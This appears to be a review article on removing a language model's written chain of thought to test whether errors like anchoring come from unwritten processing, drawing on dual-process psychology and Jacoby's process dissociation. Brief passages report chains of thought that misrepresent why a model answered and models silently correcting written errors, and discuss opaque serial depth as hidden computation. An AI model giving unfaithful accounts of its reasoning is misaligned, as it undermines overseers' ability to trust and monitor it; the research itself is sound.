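# Separating implicit from explicit reasoning in language models by ablation

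## Written and unwritten reasoning, and what an ablation is meant to show

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer a question directly, or it can first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps tend to make answers to hard problems more accurate. They are less helpful for explaining why a model makes a systematic mistake, because the mistake may come from the written reasoning or from unwritten processing that would have produced it anyway.

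In an ablation, researchers remove or disable part of a system and look at what changes. Here, they remove the written reasoning to test whether the mistake depends on it. If the model still makes the mistake, they infer that the network produces it without help from the text.

### From tokens to a chain of thought

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network transforms those lists. After training, the weights stay fixed from one question to the next. The network applies its weights in a stack of layers. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It produces a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks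 one.

At each token position, the layers share a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) describe in *Transformer Dynamics* as the "core information channel connecting successive layers". Layers read from it and add to it, and Iyer (2026) explains in *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* that every component contributes its own additive term. In its course notes, the Bau Lab credits the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The numbers in the residual stream and the other temporary values of a forward pass are the model's activations. Unlike weights, activations do not persist, and a good deal of confusion about "implicit" reasoning comes from mixing up the two.

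Within a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens but never back down, so the lower layers can't use a value that the network works out near the top. Generated text provides a route back to the lower layers. After the model picks a token, the software appends it to the input and runs the network again, so whatever the token expresses enters the next pass at the bottom. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe chain of thought as the only such route in a transformer. A model can write down a subtotal and start its next pass from it, but if it answers at once, it has to fit every step into the layers it has.

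According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer's depth limits the number of steps it can carry out one after another, and writing T tokens raises that number to T. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that these tokens add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can recognise every regular language (every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check), given standard conjectures and a mild assumption about the architecture. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, while transformers with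 unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

A model with fixed depth still has room for long computations that it doesn't write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do between one human-readable point and the next, counted in elementary operations such as an addition or a multiplication. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, their upper bound is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the text adds only eight operations. At the maximum length the bound is 4,490 operations, and for the larger Gemma 3 27B it is 11,662. A trained model may use far fewer. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that a closely related measure mostly tracks the number of layers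 across open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who puts the depth of the company's frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Chain of thought therefore supplies both content and computing time, and experiments can separate the two. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), the content mattered because a small Qwen model used its written tokens to store intermediate values on two synthetic tasks, much as a program stores variables. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), researchers replaced the steps with meaningless repeated tokens such as dots. On certain tasks the dots worked as well as real reasoning, because the activations at those positions still fed into later tokens. Dots are not a full substitute, though, because a transformer using them is still limited to problems in TC⁰. The text is also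 an unreliable record of the model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects cases in which a slanted prompt lowered accuracy by as much as 36% while the chain of thought misrepresented why, and others in which a model wrote down an error and then corrected for it without saying so. Deleting a chain of thought removes the stored values and extra forward passes along with the words.

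### Formal definitions

The most explicit definitions come from a survey, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They treat all reasoning as two stages. Given a question $x$, a model $\pi$ with weights $\theta$ first produces a trace of $M$ intermediate steps, and then an answer $a$ that depends on the question and the trace:

$$z_{1:M} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z_{1:M})$$

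In explicit reasoning, the trace is a sequence $y_{1:T}$ of natural-language steps that the model outputs along with the answer. In implicit reasoning, the trace is a sequence $h_{1:L}$ of internal states, such as activations, and the model outputs only the answer.

Two features of these definitions matter for ablation. First, Li and colleagues require *multi-step* inference for both implicit and explicit reasoning, so a model that retrieves an answer in one step, or guesses it from a surface feature of the question, is not reasoning implicitly in their sense, even if it writes nothing. People who run ablations usually use the term more broadly, for any computation towards an answer that stays in the activations. Second, the formulas present the two kinds of trace as alternatives, but a model that writes a chain of thought computes activations for every token of it, so explicit reasoning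 always involves unwritten computation too.

### Four things that papers call "implicit"

An ablation is supposed to isolate implicit reasoning in the sense of unwritten computation, but papers also use "implicit" for at least three other things.

One is reasoning that the model writes in an unexpected place. Many recent models are hybrids, with two settings for a single set of weights. In thinking mode, the model writes a chain of thought in a marked block before its answer, and in non-thinking mode it is meant to skip the block. *HyperThink* (2026) notes that a response in non-thinking mode can still contain a step-by-step solution. In *When to Continue Thinking*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) inserted a line telling the model that its thinking was over, found that it kept reasoning in the answer, and described it as "implicitly" supplementing the missing steps. A survey, *Towards Concise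 and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reports the label "implicit thinking" for reasoning that resumes in this way without a second end-of-thinking marker. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, prefer "Still-thinking". In one of their examples, the model is told to answer immediately, but it adds up the lengths of some carols and checks the sum in writing before answering 540 seconds. By the definitions of Li and colleagues, this is explicit reasoning because anyone can read the steps.

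"Implicit" can also describe knowledge stored in the weights. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) contrasts "implicit knowledge", measured from the probabilities a model gives to the next token, with the answer the model states after thinking step by step. On a task where guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded between 6% and 9% of the time with written reasoning, while the next-token probabilities contained a signal of the underlying pattern that the written reasoning did not bring out. The paper notes that this result rests on one prompt template and small samples, and that comparing two readings of the same model does not isolate what the reasoning caused. Stored knowledge also differs from computation because it is in the weights whether or not the model is running. Both written reasoning and direct answers can draw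 on it.

The last usage comes from social psychology, where an implicit attitude arises automatically, without deliberation. Psychologists look for such attitudes with indirect measures, tasks that don't require participants to report an attitude. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it is safe to infer from an indirect measure that the process was implicit. Straattaal ("street language") is an urban variety of Dutch with many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. The researchers gave 83 people an Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort words and names with two keys as fast as they can, and quicker sorting when two categories share a key indicates an association. They gave seven language models an untimed counterpart, in which the models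 picked one of two names for each word on a list, one associated with a migration background and one not. All seven models linked Straattaal to migration. With the models set to do as little reasoning as possible, scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on a scale from −1 to 1.

Then they gave the word-and-name task to forty people. The mean score was 0.84, and in 100 of 160 completed tests participants put every Straattaal word with one name and every standard word with the other. Oldenhof and colleagues take this as a sign that people spotted the categories and deliberately applied a rule. That is a reasonable inference, but a strong enough automatic association might also give uniform answers. Either way, they are right that what makes an attitude implicit is "the underlying mental process, not the method itself". In people, the reaction-time scores hardly correlated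 with openly stated ratings of the two varieties (0.19, not significant), but in the models the indirect scores and the stated ratings correlated at 0.58, even when the prompt for the indirect task named neither the language varieties nor the ethnic groups. The researchers suggest that the two tasks draw on the same learned associations by different routes. An indirect task can show that a model has an association without showing what sort of process produced the answer.

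### The basic argument

An invented example will carry the argument. Someone gives a hybrid model a description of a used bicycle and asks for a fair price. The description includes a stock number, which has no bearing on what the bicycle is worth. In thinking mode the model's average estimate is 360 euros when the stock number is 900 and 300 euros when it is 100. In non-thinking mode the averages are 370 and 300. The irrelevant number shifts the estimate by 60 euros with written steps and by 70 without. (Psychologists call this pull anchoring.) A researcher who concludes that the anchoring comes from a heuristic built into the model, rather than from its written reasoning, relies on five premises:

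1. The ablation removed the written reasoning.
2. Nothing else changed.
3. The behaviour that remains comes from a process that also runs when the model writes its reasoning out.
4. That process is a heuristic, a rule that gives an answer from a few features of the input without carrying out the full computation.
5. The source of the heuristic is the weights or the architecture (the design of the network, which training then fills with weights).

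Real studies follow a similar pattern. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models pairs of management decisions that differed only in an irrelevant feature, and varied how much thinking he requested. He predicted that more thinking would reduce bias, based on dual-process theory, the psychological account of fast intuition and slow deliberation. Anchoring appeared in all seven models and moved the answer by about a sixth of the response scale on average. More reasoning did not reliably reduce it, though the evidence for this null result is limited because the study used only five anchoring scenarios. Kraishan makes no claim about the mechanism behind the behaviour. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) does make such a claim. Impossible statistics in a source swayed models almost exactly as much as valid ones, with thinking on or off, and the paper takes the match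 as confirmation that its analysis of the network captures a "pre-reasoning component".

### The evidence each premise needs

Experimenters have to check the outputs to show that the written reasoning is gone, because a setting only records what they asked for. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a second model to judge whether the visible text contained an inferential step. They found one in 99.9% of the open-ended responses that DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave with thinking disabled. Other researchers call this leakage. Kraishan logged reasoning tokens for each call. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,188 when he had requested none, and he excluded those runs. A token log like this only covers the thinking phase, so someone still has to read the answers. In the bicycle example, they would check whether the model printed only a price.

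The claim that nothing else changed requires a controlled comparison. The model's weights, prompt wording, answer format and sampling settings all have to match. Kraishan held the weights constant for the Claude and GPT-5.1 comparisons, but thinking cannot be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 thinking model, so he had to compare them with sibling models, which have different weights. Removing the text also removes forward passes. A control condition with meaningless filler of the same length can show whether losing them made a difference.

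Matching behaviour in the two modes is a reason to suspect one shared process, but premise 3 is about what happens inside the network, so the evidence has to come from there. Researchers can copy activations from one run into another and see whether the output follows, which is called activation patching, or they can push the activations along a chosen direction. Liu and Honavar (2026) use the second method in *Thinking Leakage*. They average the residual stream at layer 20 in each mode, take the difference as a direction that represents engagement in thinking, and add or subtract it while the model generates text. Keeping the weights fixed lets them separate the weights' direct contribution from the contribution the weights make through that engagement. To test the bicycle example, researchers would find the activations that carry the stock number into the estimate in non-thinking mode,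 disable the same activations in thinking mode, and see whether the 60-euro gap closes.

To call the process a heuristic, a researcher needs to know which features of the input the answer depends on. The researcher can test this by asking many versions of the question, first varying only the stock number, then varying the bicycle's age and condition while keeping the stock number the same. If the estimates follow the stock number and barely respond to the bicycle's condition, the network appears to be using a rule of thumb. But it might instead be working out a proper valuation in its activations, with the stock number interfering partway through. To tell which is happening, the researcher has to look inside the network for the intermediate values of a valuation.

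Finding the source of the heuristic requires comparing more than one model. To test whether it comes from a late stage of training, researchers compare versions of one model from before and after that stage. To test whether it comes from the architecture, they need networks of different designs trained on the same data. Models matched this closely are scarce. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-4B, one tuned to follow instructions and one tuned to reason. They share an architecture, a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and a pre-training corpus, so any difference between them must come from the later tuning. But comparing these two models can't show whether the difference would appear in reasoning models in general or only in those tuned with the same Qwen recipe.

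## What dual-process psychology predicts, and where the comparison breaks

Researchers who compare a model with and without written reasoning usually take their predictions from dual-process theory, as Kraishan did. The theory distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking, which popular books call System 1 and System 2. Many psychologists now prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 because "system" suggests two separate mechanisms in the brain.

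### A fast answer that deliberation may override

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs $x$, then $x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10$, so the ball costs five cents.

On the default-interventionist account, the fast process supplies ten cents as a default. The slow process may then check and replace that answer, but checking takes effort and people often skip it. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, say the slow system can monitor, evaluate and sometimes override the fast one. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend a version of this account in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, but define the two types narrowly. Type 2 processes need working memory,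 the small store that holds information while people use it, and Type 1 processes don't. Speed and bias often go with Type 1, but they aren't part of the definition. Evans and Stanovich also warn against attributing all errors to Type 1 and all correct answers to Type 2.

Carried over to a language model, the answer without written steps is the default and the chain of thought is the intervention. This makes several predictions that researchers can test:

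- Removing the chain of thought should produce more of one particular wrong answer, the tempting one, on problems where the tempting answer and the correct one differ.
- Written reasoning should mostly turn wrong answers into right ones, and seldom the reverse.
- When the model does reason in writing, the default answer should still arise somewhere before the final one.
- If the likeness to people goes deep, a chain of thought should also lower accuracy on the tasks where deliberation makes people worse.

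### Rival accounts of the same human data

Some psychologists, following Steven Sloman, think that both processes start together and compete. If so, an ablation would remove one of two competitors, and the remaining behaviour would not be an early stage of the normal process. Wim De Neys and his colleagues moved further from the classic picture when they found that many people who finish with the correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem had already given it as their first, hurried response. In De Neys's "dual-process 2.0", several intuitions arise at once, some of them correct, and people deliberate when they are not confident in any of them. Beucler (2025) objects that such models are still mostly verbal and lack the detail needed to work out how the intuitions combine. For ablation studies, De Neys's finding means that a correct answer without written steps does not prove hidden deliberation.

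Others do without the division. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model a person's mind as something like a language model that completes patterns. In their theory, a rule that someone can put into words acts through the current context, while an unspoken norm acts through long-term memory. They propose that one mechanism handles both, as another explanation of the data behind dual-process models.

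In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, Prystawski and Goodman looked for the two modes, but their results didn't fit the prediction. They taught 162 people how neighbouring lights in a chain of five depended on each other, then asked them to predict one light from another, with or without a five-second limit. No quick heuristic beats chance on this task. Accuracy fell under the time limit for both neighbouring and distant lights. If the limit had switched deliberation off, accuracy should have dropped to 50% for distant lights and held up for neighbours.

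This fits people who take every step but take each one carelessly. Each light is either on or off, so two errors cancel out, and the final answer is right whenever the number of errors is even. With an error probability $p$ at each of $n$ steps, that gives

$$P(\text{correct}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (1-2p)^n\right)$$

At $p = 0.1$, accuracy is 90% for one step and 70% for four. At $p = 0.3$, it is 70% for one step and 51% for four, so a hurried reasoner can score about the same as a guesser on long problems while still working through them. But the task has no tempting wrong answer, so the experiment can't show what happens when there is one, as in the bat-and-ball problem.

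The broadest criticism is of the categories themselves. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, argue that two-system theories are too vague to test properly and that the usual evidence doesn't establish two systems. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, point out that the supposed marks of automatic thought don't always occur together. A process can be unintentional but conscious, or intentional but almost effortless, like skilled driving. Evans and Stanovich can reply that they define the types by working memory alone. This helps in psychology but makes the theory harder to apply to a transformer, which has no obvious counterpart to human working memory.

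### How psychologists suppress deliberation

Psychologists can't remove a person's deliberation, so they make it harder, most simply with a time limit. Prystawski and Goodman cite experiments on syllogisms (two premises and a conclusion) in which time limits made people rely more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed from the premises. The obvious counterpart in a model is non-thinking mode or a cap on thinking tokens.

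Time pressure leaves a person less time for everything, whereas non-thinking mode removes only a model's written steps and still runs every layer. Prystawski and Goodman found a closer match to time pressure by training small eight-layer transformers on the lights task and reading their predictions from earlier layers. The models still went through each intermediate light but did less computation at each one. A token cap causes another problem because it can cut off an argument before its conclusion. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) plans for this by attributing any drop that appears only under a capped budget to truncation rather than to thinking.

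Another method is to have people remember something, such as a string of digits, while they solve the problem, which leaves less working memory for deliberation. *Entertain, then Cancel* proposes doing the same with models. Most listeners take "some of the students passed" to mean that not all did, although the sentence would be literally true if all had. People draw this inference less often under a memory load. The paper predicts that a model with thinking off will too, and counts the prediction as false if the load changes the rate of inference by less than three percentage points both with and without thinking. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation. A transformer can look back at its whole input, so the extra material might distract it without filling a limited memory.

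De Neys's evidence comes from the two-response method, in which people give an immediate answer, often under both a deadline and a memory load, and then answer again with as much time as they like. Researchers can do the same with a model by asking for a bare answer and then letting it reason. They can also run the two stages separately, so that the model has no record of its first answer when it gives the second. This is an advantage over human studies, where people remember their first answer, because a model that has its first answer in the context may simply justify it.

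With each of these methods, psychologists infer that whatever survives the restriction is intuitive. PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* describes a study in which people still preferred a slow reasoner to a fast one when they had only a few seconds to respond or a memory task to do. The researchers concluded that the preference was itself intuitive. Ablation studies rely on the same inference, but their manipulation check is better, because a person who answers in three seconds may have deliberated for two of them. In the lights experiment, the time limit was five seconds, but people without a limit took a median of only 3.52 seconds.

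### Estimating the two processes separately

The number of tempting answers people give is a poor measure of a heuristic's strength, since someone who avoids "ten cents" may never have thought of it or may have thought of it and rejected it. In 1991, Larry Jacoby published the process dissociation procedure, a method for separating such cases that he designed for memory experiments. It uses agreeing items, on which the heuristic and the correct rule lead to the same answer, and conflict items, on which they lead to different ones.

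Let $C$ be the probability that controlled reasoning settles the answer, and $A$ the probability that the automatic heuristic settles it if control fails. $I$ is the share of agreeing items that get the shared answer, and $E$ is the share of conflict items that get the heuristic's answer. Then:

$$I = C + A(1-C), \qquad E = A(1-C)$$

On an agreeing item, either process leads to the shared answer. On a conflict item, the heuristic's answer appears only when control fails and the heuristic operates. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $C = I - E$, so $A = E/(1-C)$. If $I = 0.80$ and $E = 0.30$, then $C = 0.50$ and $A = 0.60$.

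Suppose those figures come from a model in thinking mode, and that non-thinking mode gives $I = 0.68$ and $E = 0.48$. Then $C$ drops to 0.20 while $A$ stays at 0.60. Tempting errors rise from 30% to 48% because control over the heuristic has weakened, while the heuristic itself is as strong as before. The default-interventionist account predicts this pattern for a clean ablation.

The procedure assumes that the two processes are independent, meaning that the heuristic operates equally often whether or not control succeeds. Suppose instead that $C$ is 0.50 and that the heuristic operates on 80% of the occasions when control fails but only 40% of those when it succeeds. The equations then give $A = 0.80$, which is too high, because the heuristic operates on only 60% of occasions overall. The estimate of $C$ is still correct, provided that control works equally well on both kinds of item.

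Both assumptions may fail when a model writes a chain of thought. The same weights produce the tempting answer and the written steps, so when the heuristic is strong, the model may start from the tempting answer and write steps that support it. Failed control and an active heuristic would then occur together. Conflict items may also resemble trick questions from the training data and trigger extra checking. $C$ would then differ between the two kinds of item, and $I - E$ would no longer measure it.

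Psychologists have also used the method outside memory research. According to *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), Conway and Gawronski used it in 2013 to separate the moral inclination to reject harm from the inclination to seek the best overall outcome, which conflict in a standard dilemma. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) applies the method with ten dilemmas in which the two inclinations agree and ten in which they conflict, but it measures the people in its studies, not the models.

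No published study appears to have applied Jacoby's procedure to a language model's own answers. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They gave six models dilemmas that psychologists use to estimate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a preference for inaction, and compared models answering alone with models answering in groups. They used regression instead of solving for the underlying quantities, and they define "mechanism" as patterns in outputs. Wu and Deng, in *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, apply a similar framework to three models and find that norms have more influence than consequences.

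Published results already include the accuracies needed for Jacoby's equations. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports the accuracy of 14 models on syllogisms where logic and belief agree (the conclusion is valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) and on conflict items, where they disagree. Twelve models did better when logic and belief agreed, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points. The estimates of $C$ and $A$ below are this report's own, calculated by putting the paper's accuracies into the equations. They assume that models could answer only "valid" or "invalid", so that every error on a conflict item is the belief-based answer.

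| Model | Correct, agreeing | Correct, conflict | $C$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 62.0% | 41.2% | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 85.3% | 53.6% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B A3B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0% | 82.5% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With two options, random guessing would give $A = 0.50$, so the smallest Llama is close to guessing. The 1.00 for Gemini 2.5 Flash is also weak evidence, because it is based on only the 0.8% of conflict items that the model got wrong. The procedure needs items hard enough to produce errors, and there are fewer and fewer of these for strong models. The Qwen model, which its developers trained to reason in writing, has nearly the same estimates as the larger Llama in the table. Because these are different models, the similarity doesn't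 show what removing the reasoning from either would do.

### An early test on language models

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), the first well-known attempt to bring these ideas to language models, tested OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. These models are now several generations old, but the design is still a useful template. The researchers suspected that the famous puzzles were in the training data, so they prepared 150 new ones: 50 like the bat and ball, 50 like the question of how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets, and 50 about quantities that double every day. They sorted the answers by hand into correct, intuitive but wrong, and other. They also gave the puzzles to 500 people and excluded 45 who admitted to using outside help.

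People got 38% right and gave the tempting answer 55% of the time. The smallest models mostly gave irrelevant answers. GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the tempting answer 80% of the time and the correct one 5% of the time. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT got 59% right, and the GPT-4 version got 96% right and never gave the tempting answer. Both ChatGPT versions wrote out their reasoning in most responses without being asked.

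The researchers tested whether the reasoning was responsible by prompting one model to write it out and two others to leave it out. When they told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, it wrote steps every time and its tempting answers fell from 80% to 29%. Correct answers rose only to 28%, because much of the algebra was bad. The researchers then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. As a manipulation check on this ablation, they counted the responses that still contained reasoning and found none. GPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, but GPT-4's fell from 95% to 88% and its tempting answers rose from 0% to 10%.

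The default-interventionist account predicts the rise in tempting answers, but the effect is small. GPT-4 solved most of the puzzles without writing out any steps. Hagendorff and colleagues credit this to "well-developed intuition", and they showed how a model might acquire it. After two worked examples, GPT-3-davinci-003 went from solving 2% of the widget puzzles to solving 92%. It needed seven examples to reach 92% on the doubling puzzles and 30 to reach about 78% on the bat-and-ball puzzles.

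Widget puzzles, however, need very little intuition. One of the researchers' puzzles asks how long four people take to tailor four jackets if seven people take seven hours to tailor seven jackets. The answer is seven hours, and a model can get it by repeating the number that appears most often. Two of the small GPT-3 models each got 15% of the puzzles right. Nearly all of those were widget puzzles, and the researchers attribute the correct answers to this repetition. A correct answer without written steps may therefore come from a heuristic that happens to suit the puzzle.

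Recent models do far more without writing anything in their thinking block. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 98.7% of 77 questions from an American law school admission test with thinking on and 93.5% with it off. On a set of 1,037 questions, thinking added 3.4 percentage points. It is hard to call the process behind the 93.5% score "System 1" without changing what the term means.

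### Tasks where deliberation does harm

People sometimes do worse when they think in words. For example, describing a face can make them worse at recognising it. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) took six such effects from psychology and tested whether a chain of thought hurts models on the same tasks. This is a stricter test of the analogy than the puzzles, because almost any theory predicts that working out a sum on paper will help.

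In the paper's main experiment, models were given 15 strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar and judged whether a new string belonged with them. Half of the new strings did not belong because the researchers had changed one letter. People can learn such patterns without being able to state them. Across 4,400 problems built from 100 grammars, GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% with a chain of thought. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%. Most of the other models dropped too, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. The largest gap in the paper, 36.3 points, is between OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The researchers compared two different models because they could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so this gap does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

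Written reasoning also lowered accuracy at matching faces in all six vision models tested. When models had to learn labels that mostly followed a rule but had exceptions, written reasoning increased the number of passes they needed by up to 331%.

Models did not show the human pattern on the remaining three tasks. Explaining how two statements could both be true makes people worse at noticing that they conflict, but a chain of thought generally helped models, perhaps because their training contains so much formal logic. People judge how far a glass can tilt more accurately when they imagine moving it than when they reason in words. Models have no such imagined movement to use, and reasoning made little difference. Comparing several options on many features overloads human memory, but the information fits easily into a model's context, and a chain of thought helped. Liu and colleagues had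 expected the effects to carry over only where people and models share a limitation, such as the difficulty of putting a pattern into words. That restriction is sensible, but it means the analogy yields fewer testable predictions.

Later work that switches thinking on and off in a single model supports the finding that reasoning can hurt performance. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it when the prompt included one example. The paper suggests that reasoning made the format of the answers more variable, which would explain the drop without any interference with an intuition. *BrainBench* (2026) finds that extended thinking helps with questions about social intent but hurts with some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right. *Inference-Time Reasoning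 Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the grammar result to tests of social bias, on the theory that these also measure learned statistical patterns, but its experiments find important limits to that theory. Tasks that reasoning helps and tasks that it harms form a double dissociation, but this pattern does not prove that two systems exist.

### Splitting knowledge from reasoning

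Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, turn the dual-process story into a measurement. They prompted 15 models to answer questions either directly ("fast thinking") or by giving an initial answer and then adjusting it through a chain of thought ("slow thinking"). They define a model's knowledge as its fast accuracy and its reasoning as the gain from slow thinking:

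$$\delta = A_{\text{slow}} - A_{\text{fast}} = \delta_c - \delta_o$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $\delta_c$ is the share of all questions that went from wrong to right, and $\delta_o$, termed "overthinking", is the share that went from right to wrong. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, the gain averaged 19.0 percentage points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics, −1.4 in history and −3.0 in political science.

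The split into $\delta_c$ and $\delta_o$ is the most useful part, because the net gain can hide a great deal of change. LLaMA 1B scored 35.1% both with and without reasoning, but reasoning had fixed 17.9% of the answers and spoiled 17.3%, so more than a third of the questions switched between right and wrong. Larger models spoiled far fewer answers. LLaMA 1B lost 52.6% of the answers it had got right, and LLaMA 70B lost 7.2%. "Overthinking" is a generous description of the small model's losses, though. If its second answer had no connection with the first and was right 35.1% of the time, it would lose 64.9% of its correct answers, which is not very far from the 52.6% it did lose.

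The results row for QwQ 32B can't be right as printed. It lists 10.0 points fixed and 10.0 spoiled, which would net to zero, but reports a net gain of 7.9. The correction and overthinking rates in the same row imply about 12.2 points fixed and 4.3 spoiled, which do give 7.9.

The label "knowledge" is a more serious problem, because fast accuracy includes everything the model can work out in its activations, which may involve several steps of calculation as well as recall. The equation also adds knowledge and reasoning together, which is valid only if slow thinking leaves the fast part unchanged. Finally, the slow prompt makes the model give an initial answer before it reasons. This imposes the default-interventionist order, so the results aren't evidence that models work in that order when they reason freely.

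### One set of weights

Researchers disagree about which system a language model resembles. Hagendorff and colleagues call models "System 1 thinkers" on the surface, since each token comes from a single automatic pass. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "quintessential System 2 machines", because they produce text slowly, one token after another. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the first applies to a single forward pass and the second to a long series of them. A chain of thought is such a series, and each of its passes is as automatic as the pass behind a direct answer.

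For this reason, written reasoning is unlikely to be an independent check on the fast process. In a hybrid model, a heuristic in the shared weights can affect every sentence of the reasoning as well as the direct answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify*, for example, measured how much more a source swayed four hybrid models when the source described a plausible-sounding method than when it gave only minimal detail. If thinking corrected a default, this effect should have shrunk with thinking on. It shrank slightly in Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.35 to 0.33 on the paper's scale, and grew in the other three. In Qwen3 32B it more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.24, mainly because thinking made the model give less weight to sources with minimal detail.

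Unwritten processing can also be either automatic or controlled, so that distinction need not match the one between unwritten and written reasoning. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) studied repetition priming, the tendency to process a word more easily the second time. In base models, which are trained only on the initial text, the effect was strong and survived intervening material, as an automatic process should. In models trained further to follow instructions, it depended on context and could turn into interference. On these criteria, instruction tuning made the unwritten processing more "controlled" without any chain of thought, though people matched neither kind of model.

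People and language models may also differ in the knowledge that supports deliberation. Abramski and colleagues built networks of words from free associations to represent System 1, and from definitions and category relations to represent System 2. In people, the two kinds of network had distinct structures, and the System 2 networks contained less gender bias. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the structures were not distinct in the same way, and bias was not consistently related to structure. These are small models, and a network of definitions is very different from an act of deliberation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's reasoning can draw on a store of less biased knowledge.

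Much of dual-process theory is also about when people bother to deliberate, including whether they notice a conflict, how confident they feel and how much effort they are willing to spend. In an ablation study, the experimenter decides this by changing a setting. The comparison can therefore show what a chain of thought does once it is there, but not what triggers deliberation, which the default-interventionist account relies on to explain why so many people answer "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball problem.

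## Removing written reasoning through prompts and settings, and checking that it is gone

Researchers can remove a model's written reasoning without changing its weights. In roughly increasing order of strictness, they can tell the model to answer directly, lower its effort setting, set its thinking budget to zero, use the non-thinking switch, supply an empty thinking block, cap the answer at a few tokens, or read the probabilities of the first answer token without letting the model write anything. They can also swap in a related model that doesn't reason, but this changes the weights. The looser methods leave room for reasoning elsewhere in the output, while the stricter ones tend to change more than the reasoning.

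### Asking for less

An instruction such as "reply with a number only" can be used with any model, including one available only through a chat window. It leaves the weights and sampling settings the same but changes the prompt, and models are sensitive to wording. Compliance also varies. It was complete in Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzle study but not in Zhu and colleagues' carol example. An instruction is the right choice when a model has no setting for reasoning. Trying several wordings can show whether the result depends on one of them.

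Some providers offer an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, that controls how much a model reasons. Changing it doesn't alter the prompt or, as far as outsiders can tell, the weights. With several levels, researchers can see whether a behaviour changes steadily as reasoning decreases. But the lowest level may still allow some reasoning, in which case the ablation is only partial.

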